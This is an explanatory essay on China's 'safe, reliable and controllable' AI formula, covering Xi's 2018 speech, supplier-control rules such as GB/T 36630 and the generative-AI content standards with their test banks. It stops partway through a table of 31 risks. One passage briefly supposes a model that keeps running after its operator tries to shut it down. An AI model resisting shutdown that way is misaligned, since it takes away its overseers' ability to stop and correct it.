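# "Safe, reliable and controllable": the Chinese leadership's formula for artificial intelligence

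## The October 2018 sentence and what its words leave open

"Safe, reliable and controllable" is the usual English version of *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控), three adjectives the Chinese Communist Party's leadership uses to describe the artificial intelligence (AI) it wants. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary and China's president, used them on 31 October 2018 in a speech to the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so top officials. Chinese officials and regulators have kept using them since, with some rewording. The formula comes without definitions. Its last word is the hardest to interpret, because *kekong* means only "able to be controlled" and does not specify who should have control, or over what exactly.

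### The session and its readout

Xi was speaking at a study session, a meeting at which an expert lectures the Politburo on one subject. These meetings took their present form in December 2002, under Xi's predecessor Hu Jintao. They last around two hours, with about eighty minutes of lecture, thirty of discussion and ten of closing remarks by the general secretary. Party staff review the lecture in advance and have the lecturer give a trial run.

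The sessions are only partly meant to teach the leaders something. The scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted in *Translation* (2018) by DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, wrote in 2007 that they also send signals to lower officials, build consensus at the top, advance policies and improve the leaders' image. Lower officials do not attend, so they rely on the readout, the official summary that the state news agency Xinhua publishes afterwards. For the 2018 session, and for a second one on AI in 2025, DigiChina's *Forum* identifies a Xinhua report as the most extensive public account of what Xi said.

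This limits what anyone can learn from the 2018 sentence. Xi may have explained to his colleagues what he meant by "controllable", or he may have read the word out and moved on, and the public record does not show which. The wording and order of a readout are good evidence of the line the party wanted its officials to follow, but much weaker evidence of what Xi or anyone else at the meeting meant.

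The 2018 session was that Politburo's ninth, and its topic was the current state of AI and its direction. The lecturer was Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Gao also sat on an advisory committee the government had formed earlier that year to help carry out its national AI plan. Xinhua covered the lecture in one sentence, saying that Gao explained the issue and offered some opinions and suggestions, but did not report what these were.

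A lecture from the same week gives a rough idea of what senior people in Beijing were hearing. On 26 October, the computer scientist Tan Tieniu addressed the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, according to *CHINA-INTERNAL*, a briefing from CCAS, an Indian research centre on China. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, called AI a double-edged sword and listed "loss of control over security" among the social problems it might bring, along with lost privacy and a decay of moral standards. CCAS reports that Tan also told the legislators China should develop its own core AI technologies and devices. Tan thus treated dependence on foreign technology and loss of control as separate worries. There is no evidence that the drafters of Xi's remarks drew on this lecture, however, and Tan's phrase could mean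 either a machine that escapes its operators or just a security situation that gets out of hand.

### The sentence and its neighbours

Most of the readout is about growth and competition. Xi said that AI has a "lead goose" effect, meaning that progress in it pulls other fields along behind, and wanted China to use it to gain the initiative in global competition over science and technology. The formula appears near the end, in one sentence. Yang Xiujun, a professor of Marxism at Shanghai University, quotes it from the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, of 1 November 2018; the quotation is in Yang (杨秀君, 2024), *习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略*, an article on Xi's statements about AI. It has three clauses:

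| Chinese | Pinyin | English |
|---|---|---|
| 要加强人工智能发展的潜在风险研判和防范 | yào jiāqiáng réngōng zhìnéng fāzhǎn de qiánzài fēngxiǎn yánpàn hé fángfàn | [We] must do more to assess and prevent the latent risks of AI development, |
| 维护人民利益和国家安全 | wéihù rénmín lìyì hé guójiā ānquán | protect the people's interests and national security, |
| 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 | quèbǎo réngōng zhìnéng ānquán, kěkào, kěkòng | and ensure that AI is safe/secure, reliable and controllable. |

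In the passage leading up to this sentence, Xi called for more use of AI in Chinese schools, hospitals, housing and care for the elderly. He then turned to "social governance", the party's term for managing society, from local services to public order. Here he called for smart cities, the "deep application" of AI in public security, and more AI in environmental work and public services. The formula comes next, and straight after it Xi called for research on the legal, ethical and social issues that AI raises, and for laws, institutions and ethical principles to keep its development "healthy".

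So the formula belongs to the part of the speech about risk, specifically risk from AI already in use. The word *anquan* also appears three times in a few lines. Xi wanted AI to serve public *anquan*, officials to protect national *anquan*, and AI itself to be *anquan*. A Chinese reader would notice the repetition, which makes a purely technical reading of the formula (AI that does not malfunction) look too narrow.

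The neighbouring phrases are harder to link to any one kind of control, because "the people's interests and national security" are very broad goals. A diagnostic program that harms patients would work against the first, and a foreign company's back door into a power grid would threaten the second. The party would probably see a chatbot that spreads forbidden political views as a threat to both.

Another passage in the readout helps clarify *kekong*. Well before the formula, while discussing research, Xi told officials to ensure that critical and core AI technologies are "firmly grasped in our own hands", in DigiChina's translation. This is a demand for independence from foreign suppliers, and it explicitly makes China the controller. Xi's drafters had therefore already said, in plainer language and in a more fitting place, that China must control the technology it depends on. They did not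 need *kekong* to repeat this at the end of a passage about public services and risk.

This argument carries some weight, but it isn't decisive. Party documents constantly repeat themselves, so the earlier appearance of a point is only weak evidence that it isn't being made again. Dependence on foreign chips is a national security problem by almost any definition, and the formula comes directly after the words "national security". Chinese policy had also used *kekong* about foreign suppliers for years before 2018, so some officials would have made that association unprompted. The "own hands" passage shows that the formula makes sense without the supplier meaning, but not that Xi excluded it.

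People who followed the session through English-language state media could not have made the comparison. The next morning's *China Daily* report, *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (Cao, 2018), included Xi's wish for a good command of key core technologies but omitted both the warning about risk and the formula. DigiChina's editors said they translated the Chinese readout because official media often supply much less detail in English.

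Yang, a Chinese academic, sorts Xi's statements on AI into four groups and puts the formula under ethical norms, separate from the statements about winning the global technology race. Yang reads the next sentence of the speech, about laws, institutions and ethics, as setting out how China is to make AI safe, reliable and controllable. On that reading, controllable AI would be more or less the same as AI that is subject to proper rules. Yang was writing as a commentator six years after the speech, so this is evidence of how the party's own scholars came to read the formula, not of what its drafters intended.

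### The same wording in the 2017 plan

Xi's drafters took the three adjectives from an existing document. The State Council, China's cabinet, had released its national AI strategy on 20 July 2017, fifteen months before the study session. The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), or New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, sets goals up to 2030, by which time China is to be the world's main centre of AI innovation. Its opening survey includes a paragraph on uncertainty. AI, the State Council wrote there, may change the structure of employment, strain the law and social ethics, violate personal privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. The government should therefore take the risks seriously and act early to prevent and restrain them while it develops AI vigorously. The paragraph ends:

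> 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控发展

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) has "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". Xi's 2018 sentence uses the same verb, *quebao* ("ensure"), and the same three adjectives in the same order, but leaves out the final Chinese word, *fazhan* (发展, "development"). The adjectives therefore describe AI itself in 2018, rather than how it develops.

Taken literally, this is a real change. "Controllable development" is a process that a government can steer by deciding which projects to fund and which products to allow. "Controllable AI" sounds more like a property of the technology, one that an engineer could build into a system and an inspector could test for. But the change in wording may not mean much, because the 2018 sentence still opens with the risks of "AI development", and whoever shortened the phrase may simply have dropped a noun.

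The list of dangers also changed, from jobs, privacy, law and international norms in the State Council's version to the people's interests and national security in Xi's readout. The later list is more political and less specific.

The plan also contains the shorter pair *anquan kekong*, without "reliable", in two places. One is a list of aims for research and industry: China should be ahead in theory, hold the commanding heights in technology, and be *anquan kekong* in applications. Here the State Council treated technological leadership and controllability as separate aims, and applied controllability to the use of AI. The "own hands" passage of 2018 supports the same reading.

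The other place is the chapter on supervision, where the State Council wanted regulators to watch AI's effects on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the longer term, and to keep the technology's development "within a safe and controllable range" (安全可控范围内). The verb in that sentence is *guizhi* (规制), "to regulate", so the regulator is in effect the controller, and what it controls is the development of a whole technology.

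### What the three adjectives mean

*Anquan* can mean safety, which is freedom from accidental harm, or security, which is protection from hostile acts or threats to the state. In the 2017 plan, the State Council applied the word to food, the operation of nuclear power stations, computer networks, data, the economy and the nation. An English translator has to choose between the two meanings each time (DigiChina's translators chose "safe" for the 2017 sentence and "secure" for the 2018 one), but a Chinese official can use the word without deciding which is meant. The mention of national security just before the formula favours "security", but "safety" remains a possible reading.

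*Kekao*, "reliable", is easier to interpret. It combines *ke* (可), "can", and *kao* (靠), "to lean on". Applied to a machine, it means that the machine consistently works as expected. The 2017 plan uses the word in this engineering sense when it calls for highly reliable sensors for networked devices. The party also speaks of "politically reliable" (政治可靠) soldiers and officials, but nothing in the 2018 readout applies that sense to AI.

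*Kekong* has the same construction, with *kong* (控), "to control", as its second character. It describes something that can be controlled but does not identify who controls it. English adjectives in "-able", such as "controllable", work the same way, so the translation did not create this gap. Chinese writers can easily fill it by putting a noun such as "human" in front of the word, but Xi's drafters did not.

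The grammar of the rest of the sentence does not resolve this. It opens with *yao* (要), "must", and has no subject, as is normal in Chinese official prose. Xi was instructing the party and the government, so they are the ones who must assess the risks, protect the people's interests and ensure that AI has the three qualities. This does not mean that they must also be the ones able to control the AI, just as a transport ministry can ensure that every car has working brakes for its driver to use.

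The sentence is just as unclear about what is to be controlled. "AI" could refer to a single system, the technology in general, the industry that makes it, or its effects on society.

"Controllable" also has a much weaker sense that is easy to miss in English. Chinese officials often say of a problem, such as local government debt or a bank's bad loans, that "the risk is controllable" (*fengxian kekong*, 风险可控). This can mean only that the authorities can cope with the problem and do not expect it to get out of hand. It does not imply that anyone has a specific means of controlling it. The 2018 sentence begins with risk, and the "safe and controllable range" of the 2017 plan is close to the same idea. An official used to this kind of prose could naturally take Xi to mean that AI should not be allowed to cause more trouble than the state can handle.

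On that reading, *kekong* implies no particular technical feature, and the question of who the controller is hardly arises. The interpretation deserves to be taken seriously because much official language is this unspecific. The main objection is that Xi called for controllable AI rather than describing the risk as controllable.

Yang warns that the logic of capital, platform companies and hostile forces can easily manipulate and control AI, and that recommendation algorithms can spread ideas the party regards as errors, such as "historical nihilism" (its term for unwelcome accounts of its own past). AI in this account is fully controllable, but the wrong people control it. Anyone who shares this worry needs *kekong* to mean controllable by the right people, which goes beyond its dictionary sense.

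### Three candidate meanings

Once the weak sense is set aside, "controllable" could be a demand for any of three kinds of control. The wording of 2018 does not decide between them. Regulations and technical standards are more promising evidence, because their authors have to tell somebody to do something. The questions to put to them are these:

- Supply control: must China control the chips, software and suppliers on which its AI depends, so that no foreign government or company can cut them off or interfere with them?
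- Content control: must the party-state control what AI systems may say, and what material developers may train them on?
- Human control: must people be able to oversee an AI system, intervene in its operation and stop it?

A system could meet one of these demands and fail the others. A chatbot that runs entirely on Chinese chips may still produce text that the censors forbid, and a model that gives the approved answer to every political question may keep running after its operator tries to shut it down.

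## Control over suppliers: "secure and controllable" technology

Control over suppliers has the longest documentary record of the three. Chinese officials called for "secure and controllable" (*anquan kekong*) hardware and software years before the leadership applied similar words to AI, and in 2014 they began putting the phrase in rules on what banks could buy and what vendors had to hand over. If *kekong* already had a settled meaning when Xi's drafters used it, these rules are the most likely place to find it.

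### Dependence on American equipment

By 2013, Chinese policymakers had been using the phrase for at least five years, according to The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017). It became an international issue only after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for US intelligence, began leaking documents about American surveillance.

The worry behind it predated the leaks. China's networks ran largely on American products, and Chinese commentators had nicknamed eight US companies (Cisco, IBM, Google, Qualcomm, Intel, Apple, Oracle and Microsoft) the "Eight Guardian Warriors", a name that recalled the Eight-Nation Alliance, whose armies occupied Beijing in 1900. American politicians had made much the same argument about Chinese equipment. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that China might spy through hardware from Huawei and ZTE, and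 readers in Beijing could ask whether Washington might do the same through Cisco's.

In 2016 Xi was still complaining that China was "under others' control in core technologies of key fields" (The China Project's translation). "Control" here means control by foreigners, which China has to escape.

### The banking rules of 2014

The China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC), then the country's bank supervisor, was the first to turn the phrase into detailed requirements that foreign companies noticed. It issued Circular 39 on 3 September 2014, together with the state planning commission and the ministries for science and industry. Circular 317, which followed on 26 December, gave the details for the first year.

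According to KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015), the two circulars required each bank to increase its use of secure and controllable IT by at least 15% a year from 2015, until it reached 75% in 2019. (The regulators probably meant percentage points of a bank's total IT, since five yearly increases of 15 points make 75.) Each bank also had to spend at least 5% of its annual IT budget on research into such technology.

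To decide what counted, the CBRC divided banking IT into 10 categories and 68 subcategories, from cash machines to consulting services, and gave each its own conditions. King & Wood Mallesons, a law firm, picked out four:

- Vendors generally had to set up research and service centres in China.
- For certain products, Chinese citizens or institutions had to own or control the intellectual property.
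- For certain products, vendors had to file the source code, the human-readable text of a program, with the CBRC.
- The risk in a product's supply chain had to be "controllable", which the firm thought might amount to using more local vendors.

According to The China Project, vendors also had to use encryption that the Chinese government had certified.

The CBRC's general definition was milder than these conditions. Technology was secure and controllable if it met a bank's security needs and left the bank in control of three kinds of risk, described by Chen, Han and Zhang, lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. Technology risk included a bank becoming unable to identify, monitor and control problems because of a product it used. Outsourcing risk meant losing technical skill, or suffering interruptions and leaks, because contractors did the work. Supply chain risk meant that a bank could not get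 repairs, support or upgrades because a supplier had stopped delivering or intellectual property rights prevented it.

"Controllable" here means roughly that a bank can run, repair and replace its own systems without depending on a vendor's goodwill, which a careful IT department in any country would want. KPMG's list of the official objectives includes this ability of an organisation to control its critical systems independently. But the list also includes ending external reliance for core technologies and doing more research on locally grown applications, which are goals for a country rather than for a bank.

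The dispute was mostly about how the CBRC proposed to judge whether a bank controlled its technology. A patent holder's nationality and a laboratory's address are easy to check, but they are poor measures of whether a bank's engineers can fix a crashed database.

The rules were not simply a ban on foreign technology, either. Officials wanted banks to start with products that had a mature market, such as network devices, storage and smaller servers, and to move gradually from large, closed mainframes to clusters of x86 servers. The x86 processor design comes from Intel, one of the Eight Guardian Warriors. KPMG thought foreign vendors might also qualify by sharing know-how through joint ventures or joint research with Chinese companies. Chen and colleagues found that some people in the market took "independent control" to mean localisation, while others thought a foreign manufacturer could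 satisfy it by sharing its intellectual property or opening a technical centre in China. The three lawyers themselves thought the CBRC had not yet said what the criteria were.

Few people could check, because the December circular was not public in early 2015, as Regulation Tomorrow's *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (2015) pointed out. Schaub (2015), another lawyer at King & Wood Mallesons, described a panic among financial institutions and vendors, many of whom saw the rules as a big step towards shutting them out of the Chinese market. In February the CBRC issued a clarification on the filing of source code and the ownership of intellectual property, among other things, but by then governments had become involved in the dispute.

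### The American objection and the suspension

On 26 March 2015 the United States raised the rules in the World Trade Organization's committee on trade-related investment measures. According to an analysis from National Chengchi University (2015) in Taiwan, US officials did not question China's right to improve the security of its networks, but argued that the rules would severely restrict Chinese banks' use of foreign technology and give Chinese vendors an advantage. They said China was therefore breaking three promises: to treat foreign goods no worse than domestic ones, to impose no local-content requirements, and to let state-owned companies buy on purely commercial grounds.

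The next month the US commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, met Premier Li Keqiang, and the Chinese government soon announced that it would suspend the rules.

Banks continued to follow the rules after they were suspended. *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China*, a 2018 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese industry had already learned from the episode which vendors the government preferred. Banks and other companies kept asking suppliers whether they were "secure and controllable", although no official definition was in force. Chinese vendors put the phrase in their advertising, and foreign vendors noticed an effect on their market shares. In October 2015 China's insurance regulator used the phrase in draft rules, and the United States objected again.

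The suspension may even have made the phrase harder to interpret. For a few months, vendors could at least look for their products among 68 subcategories. Afterwards, their customers wanted a quality that no one had officially described.

### The cybersecurity reviews of 2017

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) supplied a new description on 4 February 2017. China's Cybersecurity Law, which was to take effect that June, required a national security review of some purchases by operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning networks whose failure could do grave damage to the country. The CAC's draft measures explained what reviewers would look for, and their basic criterion was whether a product or service was secure and controllable. The CAC broke this down into several risks, which the law blog Inside Privacy summarised:

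- that someone might unlawfully control a product or service, interfere with it or interrupt it;
- that something might go wrong in development, delivery or technical support;
- that a provider might illegally collect, store, process or use its customers' data;
- that a provider might exploit its customers' reliance on it to compete unfairly or harm them;
- that the product might harm national security or the public interest in some other way.

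In The China Project's translation, the first item covers "the risks of illegal control, interference, and interruption". The word "illegal" applies to a hacker who takes over a pumping station or a manufacturer that switches it off from abroad, but not to a Chinese police officer acting under Chinese law. The CAC could therefore test a product for unwanted control without limiting the state's own control.

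Apart from the catch-all, most of the list is about what suppliers might do to their customers. The CAC kept the CBRC's concern about interrupted supply and added concerns about consumers' data and fair competition. Its criteria did not mention Chinese ownership of intellectual property or a quota. But Party bodies, government departments and companies in key sectors such as finance, telecommunications and energy could buy only products that had passed a review.

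The CAC issued the measures in May 2017 on a trial basis. Neither the draft nor the May version specified how reviewers would measure the risks. The draft listed laboratory tests, on-site inspections, online monitoring and supplier background checks, but gave no details. A year later, CSIS called the system a "black box" and found that the CAC had published no criteria or metrics for approval and apparently did not intend to. A complaint from a customer or a competitor could also trigger a review of a product that had been on sale for years.

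### What a "controllable" product is in GB/T 36630

A national standard on the security and controllability of IT products, GB/T 36630, gives a more precise definition. It was published on 17 September 2018, six weeks before Xi spoke to the Politburo, and took effect on 1 April 2019. The catalogue entry for the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 36630.5-2018* (2018) gives the official Chinese title, which contains the words *anquan kekong*. The "T" marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory. One part sets out general principles, and other parts cover central processing units (CPUs), operating systems, office software and general-purpose computers.

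*GB/T 36630.1-2018* (2018), the general part of the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, defines the purpose of controllability as protecting three rights that the user holds against the supplier.

| Right | What the user can do | What the supplier must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Data control | Control its own data | Obtain the data without authorisation |
| Product control | Control the products it owns and uses | Control or manipulate them over the network without authorisation |
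| Product selection | Choose products independently | Exploit the user's dependence, for example by refusing reasonable support, forcing updates or maliciously cutting off supply |

This is about as direct an answer as Chinese policy gives to the question "controllable by whom?" The user is whoever runs the product, such as a ministry, a state bank or a private company.

Evaluators then score a product on a set of indicators. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 36630.3-2018* (2018) lists eight for operating systems. Four concern the product and its development: how transparent the design is, whether the supplier can reproduce the product, whether it can develop the key technologies, and how well the product fits into the surrounding security ecosystem. Two concern whether the supplier can keep delivering and whether its own supply chain is dependable. The last two are service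 quality and the proper handling of users' data.

Some products also face a "priority" item, which evaluators check before anything else. In the drafters' example, a court has ruled that a CPU maker infringed somebody's intellectual property, and the company has not put the matter right. The chip scores 0 and the evaluation stops there, even if its supply chain is excellent and its design completely open. An operating system in the same position would not automatically score 0, because the part of the standard that covers operating systems has no priority items.

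The CPU part, State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 36630.2-2018* (2018), requires suppliers to own the relevant intellectual property or use it lawfully. A licensed foreign design could meet that condition, whereas in the 2014 banking rules the CBRC had wanted Chinese citizens or institutions to own or control the rights in certain products.

The same part also states that the evaluation does not cover a processor's security functions or their performance, for which buyers must consult other standards. A chip could therefore in principle score highly for being *anquan kekong* and still be easy to hack. In this standard the phrase is about a customer's dependence on its supplier, and *anquan* has little independent meaning.

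That makes the definition risky to apply to AI. A user with all three rights could run an AI model on its own computers, keep its data private and refuse unwanted updates, but the model might still do things the user never intended. None of the eight operating-system indicators is designed to detect that. Officials who applied the supplier meaning to AI itself would have had to ignore most of what makes AI different from other technology.

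### Protectionism or security?

Foreign companies and their governments have mostly regarded all this as protectionism. CSIS calls "secure and controllable" a code word for favouring Chinese companies and says it rests on a mistaken belief that geography matters for security. Its detailed complaints are about the scoring of CPUs, operating systems and office software. Suppliers had to be able to "completely reproduce the full process of product design". Evaluators would judge whether a supplier's products and core team were free from economic and political influence, a test that any American company would struggle to pass during a trade war. There was no official pass mark, so each customer could set its own.

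The makeup of the drafting committee gives some support to the charge. The named drafters of the CPU part include government institutes and Chinese chip designers such as Loongson, Phytium and Zhaoxin, but no foreign chipmaker under its own name. CSIS reports that the committee had let foreign companies into some of its working groups from 2016, but when they blocked a proposal on a security chip, it moved the matter to a group they could not join. Chinese officials were also open about wanting to help domestic industry. The introduction to the CPU part gives the rapid development of the processor industry as one of the reasons for the standard.

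The Chinese security argument is stronger than its critics allow. CSIS is right that a supplier's location does not determine whether its software is well written, but it does determine which government can order the supplier to stop delivering. Even if a router has no flaws and its manufacturer is honest, the customer will be in trouble if a foreign government forbids the manufacturer to sell spare parts. The CBRC, the CAC and GB/T 36630 all listed interruption among the risks, and even a well-run foreign vendor cannot remove it. This risk does not show that banks needed a 75% quota, nor does it support less relevant conditions, such as a local service centre for every vendor. Chinese officials had both motives, but seldom had to choose between them because both usually favoured the same purchases.

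### Keeping foreigners out and letting the state in

The term "state control" covers two different aims of these rules. One is to prevent foreign companies and governments from controlling systems in China, and the other is to give the Chinese state access to those systems. These aims can conflict, because a backdoor for the police is also a weakness that a foreign spy might find.

Most of the conditions described so far, such as Chinese ownership of patents, a steady supply and the right to refuse a forced update, serve to keep foreigners out. The purpose of filing source code is more ambiguous. A regulator with a copy can search it for a foreign back door or keep it in case the vendor leaves the country, but it can also look for flaws to exploit or pass the code to a competitor, and vendors could not rule this out. Microsoft responded with "Transparency Centers", where customers with security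 concerns can read its code in a controlled setting. It announced one for Beijing in 2016, and The China Project suggested that such centers might satisfy Chinese reviewers without endangering trade secrets. The committee drafting the CPU standard reportedly removed the source code requirement late in the process, though CSIS warned that evaluators could still ask for the code under vaguer headings such as "verification".

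The Chinese government can use other laws to get access for itself. The Counterterrorism Law of 2015 requires both Chinese and foreign telecommunications and internet companies to give the authorities technical interfaces and help with decryption. The rights in GB/T 36630 do not protect against this, because they bind suppliers and forbid only what suppliers do "without authorisation". A Chinese bank with complete control over its computers, as the standard defines it, is still subject to Chinese police powers. So *kekong* in the supply strand mainly means keeping foreigners out.

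### "Independent and controllable"

Chinese officials also use the phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), or "independent and controllable", for technology that does not depend on foreigners. *Zizhu* means acting on one's own authority, so adding it to *kekong* makes it fairly clear that the country or company itself should be in control.

Officials can use the two phrases for different things in the same document, although the phrases overlap a great deal in practice and English-language commentary often treats them as synonyms. *央行：增强移动金融安全可控能力* (Ren 任晓, 2015), a financial newspaper article, summarises guidance on mobile payments and banking that the People's Bank of China, the central bank, published in January 2015. The bank made *anquan kekong* the guiding principle and told banks to pursue it by giving preference to products and encryption algorithms that were *zizhu kekong*. It thus treated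 independence as a means to a secure and controllable payment system.

The same relation appears ten years later in a draft standard for *xinchuang* (信创), China's programme for replacing foreign IT with domestic products. *技术系统信创成熟度评价体系* (2025), a voluntary standard for measuring an organisation's progress with the replacement, defines *xinchuang* as making breakthroughs in core technologies such as chips, operating systems and databases, and building a "secure and controllable" IT industry. The intended result is domestic substitution and independent and controllable technology. The standard is for government bodies, companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It gives "self-reliant and controllable" as the English equivalent of *xinchuang*.

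An industry alliance for the protection of critical infrastructure has also drafted a guide, *基于网络靶场的软件自主可控能力测试指南* (2024), to testing whether software is *zizhu kekong*. The tests take place on a cyber range, a simulated network where engineers can stage attacks. In its own English title, the alliance translates the term as "autonomous and controllable", which doesn't refer to autonomous machines such as self-driving cars, though a reader interested in AI could easily think it does.

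The 2018 formula lacks *zizhu* ("independent"). A foreign model with excellent safety controls could be controllable in the everyday sense but would still fail the test of independence. When Xi wanted to stress independence in 2025, he used *zizhu kekong* ("independent and controllable").

### From operating systems to AI

A government purchasing standard from December 2023 shows how the supplier strand has developed since GB/T 36630. In *操作系统政府采购需求标准* (2023), the finance and industry ministries set compulsory and optional requirements for the operating systems that public bodies buy. The list for desktop computers begins with a compulsory requirement that the system support several CPU architectures. The ministries' reasons are probably much like those behind the "product selection right" of 2018, since a ministry whose software runs on several kinds of chip can change its chip supplier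 without replacing that software.

The procedure is far less intrusive than the one the CBRC had in mind in 2014. A supplier only has to promise in writing that its product meets the requirements. The buyer is not allowed to demand test reports or certificates at the bidding stage, but checks the product on delivery.

In May 2018, five months before Xi's speech, Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, applied the vocabulary of secure IT to AI, saying that the highest principle for AI research and development was "security and controllability". CSIS quotes this as an example of a private company using the government's code word to promote its products. That may be right, but "highest principle" would be an odd description of a policy for choosing suppliers. It sounds more like a statement about how AI itself should behave. If Li meant it that way, the meaning of the phrase had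 begun to change before the Politburo met.

Chinese scholars can argue for independence in AI without using the term *kekong*. In *人工智能治理中的技术自主权*, Zhao (赵精武, 2025), a law professor at Beihang University in Beijing, proposes a "right to technological autonomy" (技术自主权) as an extension of the sovereignty China claims over its part of the internet. It would entitle every state to manage its own technological development, choose its partners and take equivalent countermeasures against others. Zhao's keyword is *zizhu*, and the threat he describes comes from other states rather than from machines.

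Such countermeasures can also apply to exports. In October 2026 China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The rules for banks, the cybersecurity reviews and GB/T 36630 all addressed the danger that a foreign supplier, or its government, might cut off a Chinese customer. Export controls give Beijing similar leverage over foreign customers who come to depend on Chinese AI.

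## Control over content: safety rules for what AI systems may say

Supplier rules such as GB/T 36630 do not cover what an AI system says. A ministry could hold all three of the user's rights in that standard and still run a chatbot that tells citizens the party should give up power. Chinese regulators have written separate content rules for generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video). They describe their aim as *anquan* ("safe"), the first of the three adjectives in the leadership's formula.

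### The Interim Measures of 2023

The basic text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other central government bodies issued on 10 July 2023. It took effect on 15 August and covers services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. A company or university that builds a model and keeps it in-house is exempt, however powerful the model is, so the regulators were evidently more worried about what the public would see than about what the model could do.

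Article 4 sets out five duties. The first is to uphold "core socialist values", the party's official list of twelve virtues, which runs from patriotism and harmony to democracy and freedom. These values are too vague to test a chatbot's answer against, so the same clause also lists things a service must not generate. They include calls to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, anything that endangers national security or harms the country's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". The other four duties, most of which could also appear in a European regulation, are to prevent discrimination, to respect intellectual property and fair competition, to respect people's privacy, reputation and health, and to make services more transparent and their output more accurate and reliable.

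Article 9 makes the provider legally responsible as the producer of the content. An AI company therefore cannot attribute illegal output to someone else, as the operator of an online forum can when a user writes an offending post. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities.

Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), by the political scientists Pan and Xu, describes this filing as government approval before release. It cites CAC figures showing that 238 services completed the process in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a Central European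 institute for Asian studies.

### What a provider does before launch

A national standard, GB/T 45654, sets out how a company can show that its model upholds socialist values, which the Interim Measures do not explain. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and its sister agency for standards issued it on 25 April 2025, and it has been in force since 1 November. It appears in English as SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Like GB/T 36630, it is formally a recommendation, but its stated purpose is to support filing and testing, so a company that ignored it would have to satisfy the CAC some other way. The drafting group included Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

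The provider first checks its training data. It examines a random sample from each source, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting anything and again after collection. If more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy" material, the provider may not use that source. It must also have several sources for each language and combine foreign and Chinese material in a "reasonable" proportion, which SAMR does not quantify.

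Next, the provider filters everything it has kept, using keywords, classification models (software that sorts text into categories) and human spot checks. The keyword library should hold at least 10,000 entries, and staff should update it weekly.

The next step is labelling, in which people or software mark up examples of prompts and responses from which the model learns how to behave. The provider must train and test its labellers, and the person who labels an item may not also review it. SAMR separates "functional" labelling, which teaches the model to do a job, from "safety" labelling, which teaches it what to avoid. Functional labelling needs only spot checks, but any batch containing illegal material must be discarded. A human reviewer must approve every item of safety labelling.

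During training, the provider must treat output safety as one of the main measures of quality. It then tests the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering every listed risk and every language and medium the service offers. Staff should update the bank at least once a month, presumably because the list of sensitive subjects keeps changing.

There are also two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One holds questions that the model should refuse, and the other holds questions that it should answer. The pass marks are as follows:

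| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | 96% free of illegal and unhealthy material |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% free of it |
| The model's answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | 90% free of all listed risks |
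| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Only the 90% figure in this table and the 5% limit for data sources come from the main body of the standard. The other figures are in an appendix of assessment methods marked "for reference".

The 90% pass mark is surprisingly lenient, since a model can pass even if one answer in ten contains forbidden material. It is probably this low because nobody knows how to make a language model that never produces such material. Providers can also catch some of the failures with filters outside the model.

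The rules also limit how often a model may refuse questions it should answer. These questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, national image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A company therefore can't pass by having its chatbot avoid every question about China. The chatbot has to discuss Chinese politics, and 90% of its answers must be acceptable. But each company writes its own questions and can leave out the awkward ones.

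Once the service is running, the provider must monitor what users type, employ enough human monitors for the size of the service, and repeat the assessment after any major update. It must also suspend users who keep entering illegal material.

Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, doubt that the government can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. The CAC does at least check on companies, and from April to July 2025 it ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". According to its report on the results, quoted by Pan and Xu, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict rules for collecting web pages, while other companies, including 360, made their filters better at recognising politically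 sensitive and pornographic content.

### The 31 risks

Under the standard, an answer is safe if it contains none of 31 risks, which SAMR groups under five headings. The last column of the table shows the minimum number of test questions a provider must devote to each group, calculated from the minimum for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ("socialist core values") | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 400 |
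| Personal: discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health | 450 |
| Personal: individual rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy | 140 |
| Commercial | 5 | Breach of intellectual property, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
| Technical | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance | 40 |

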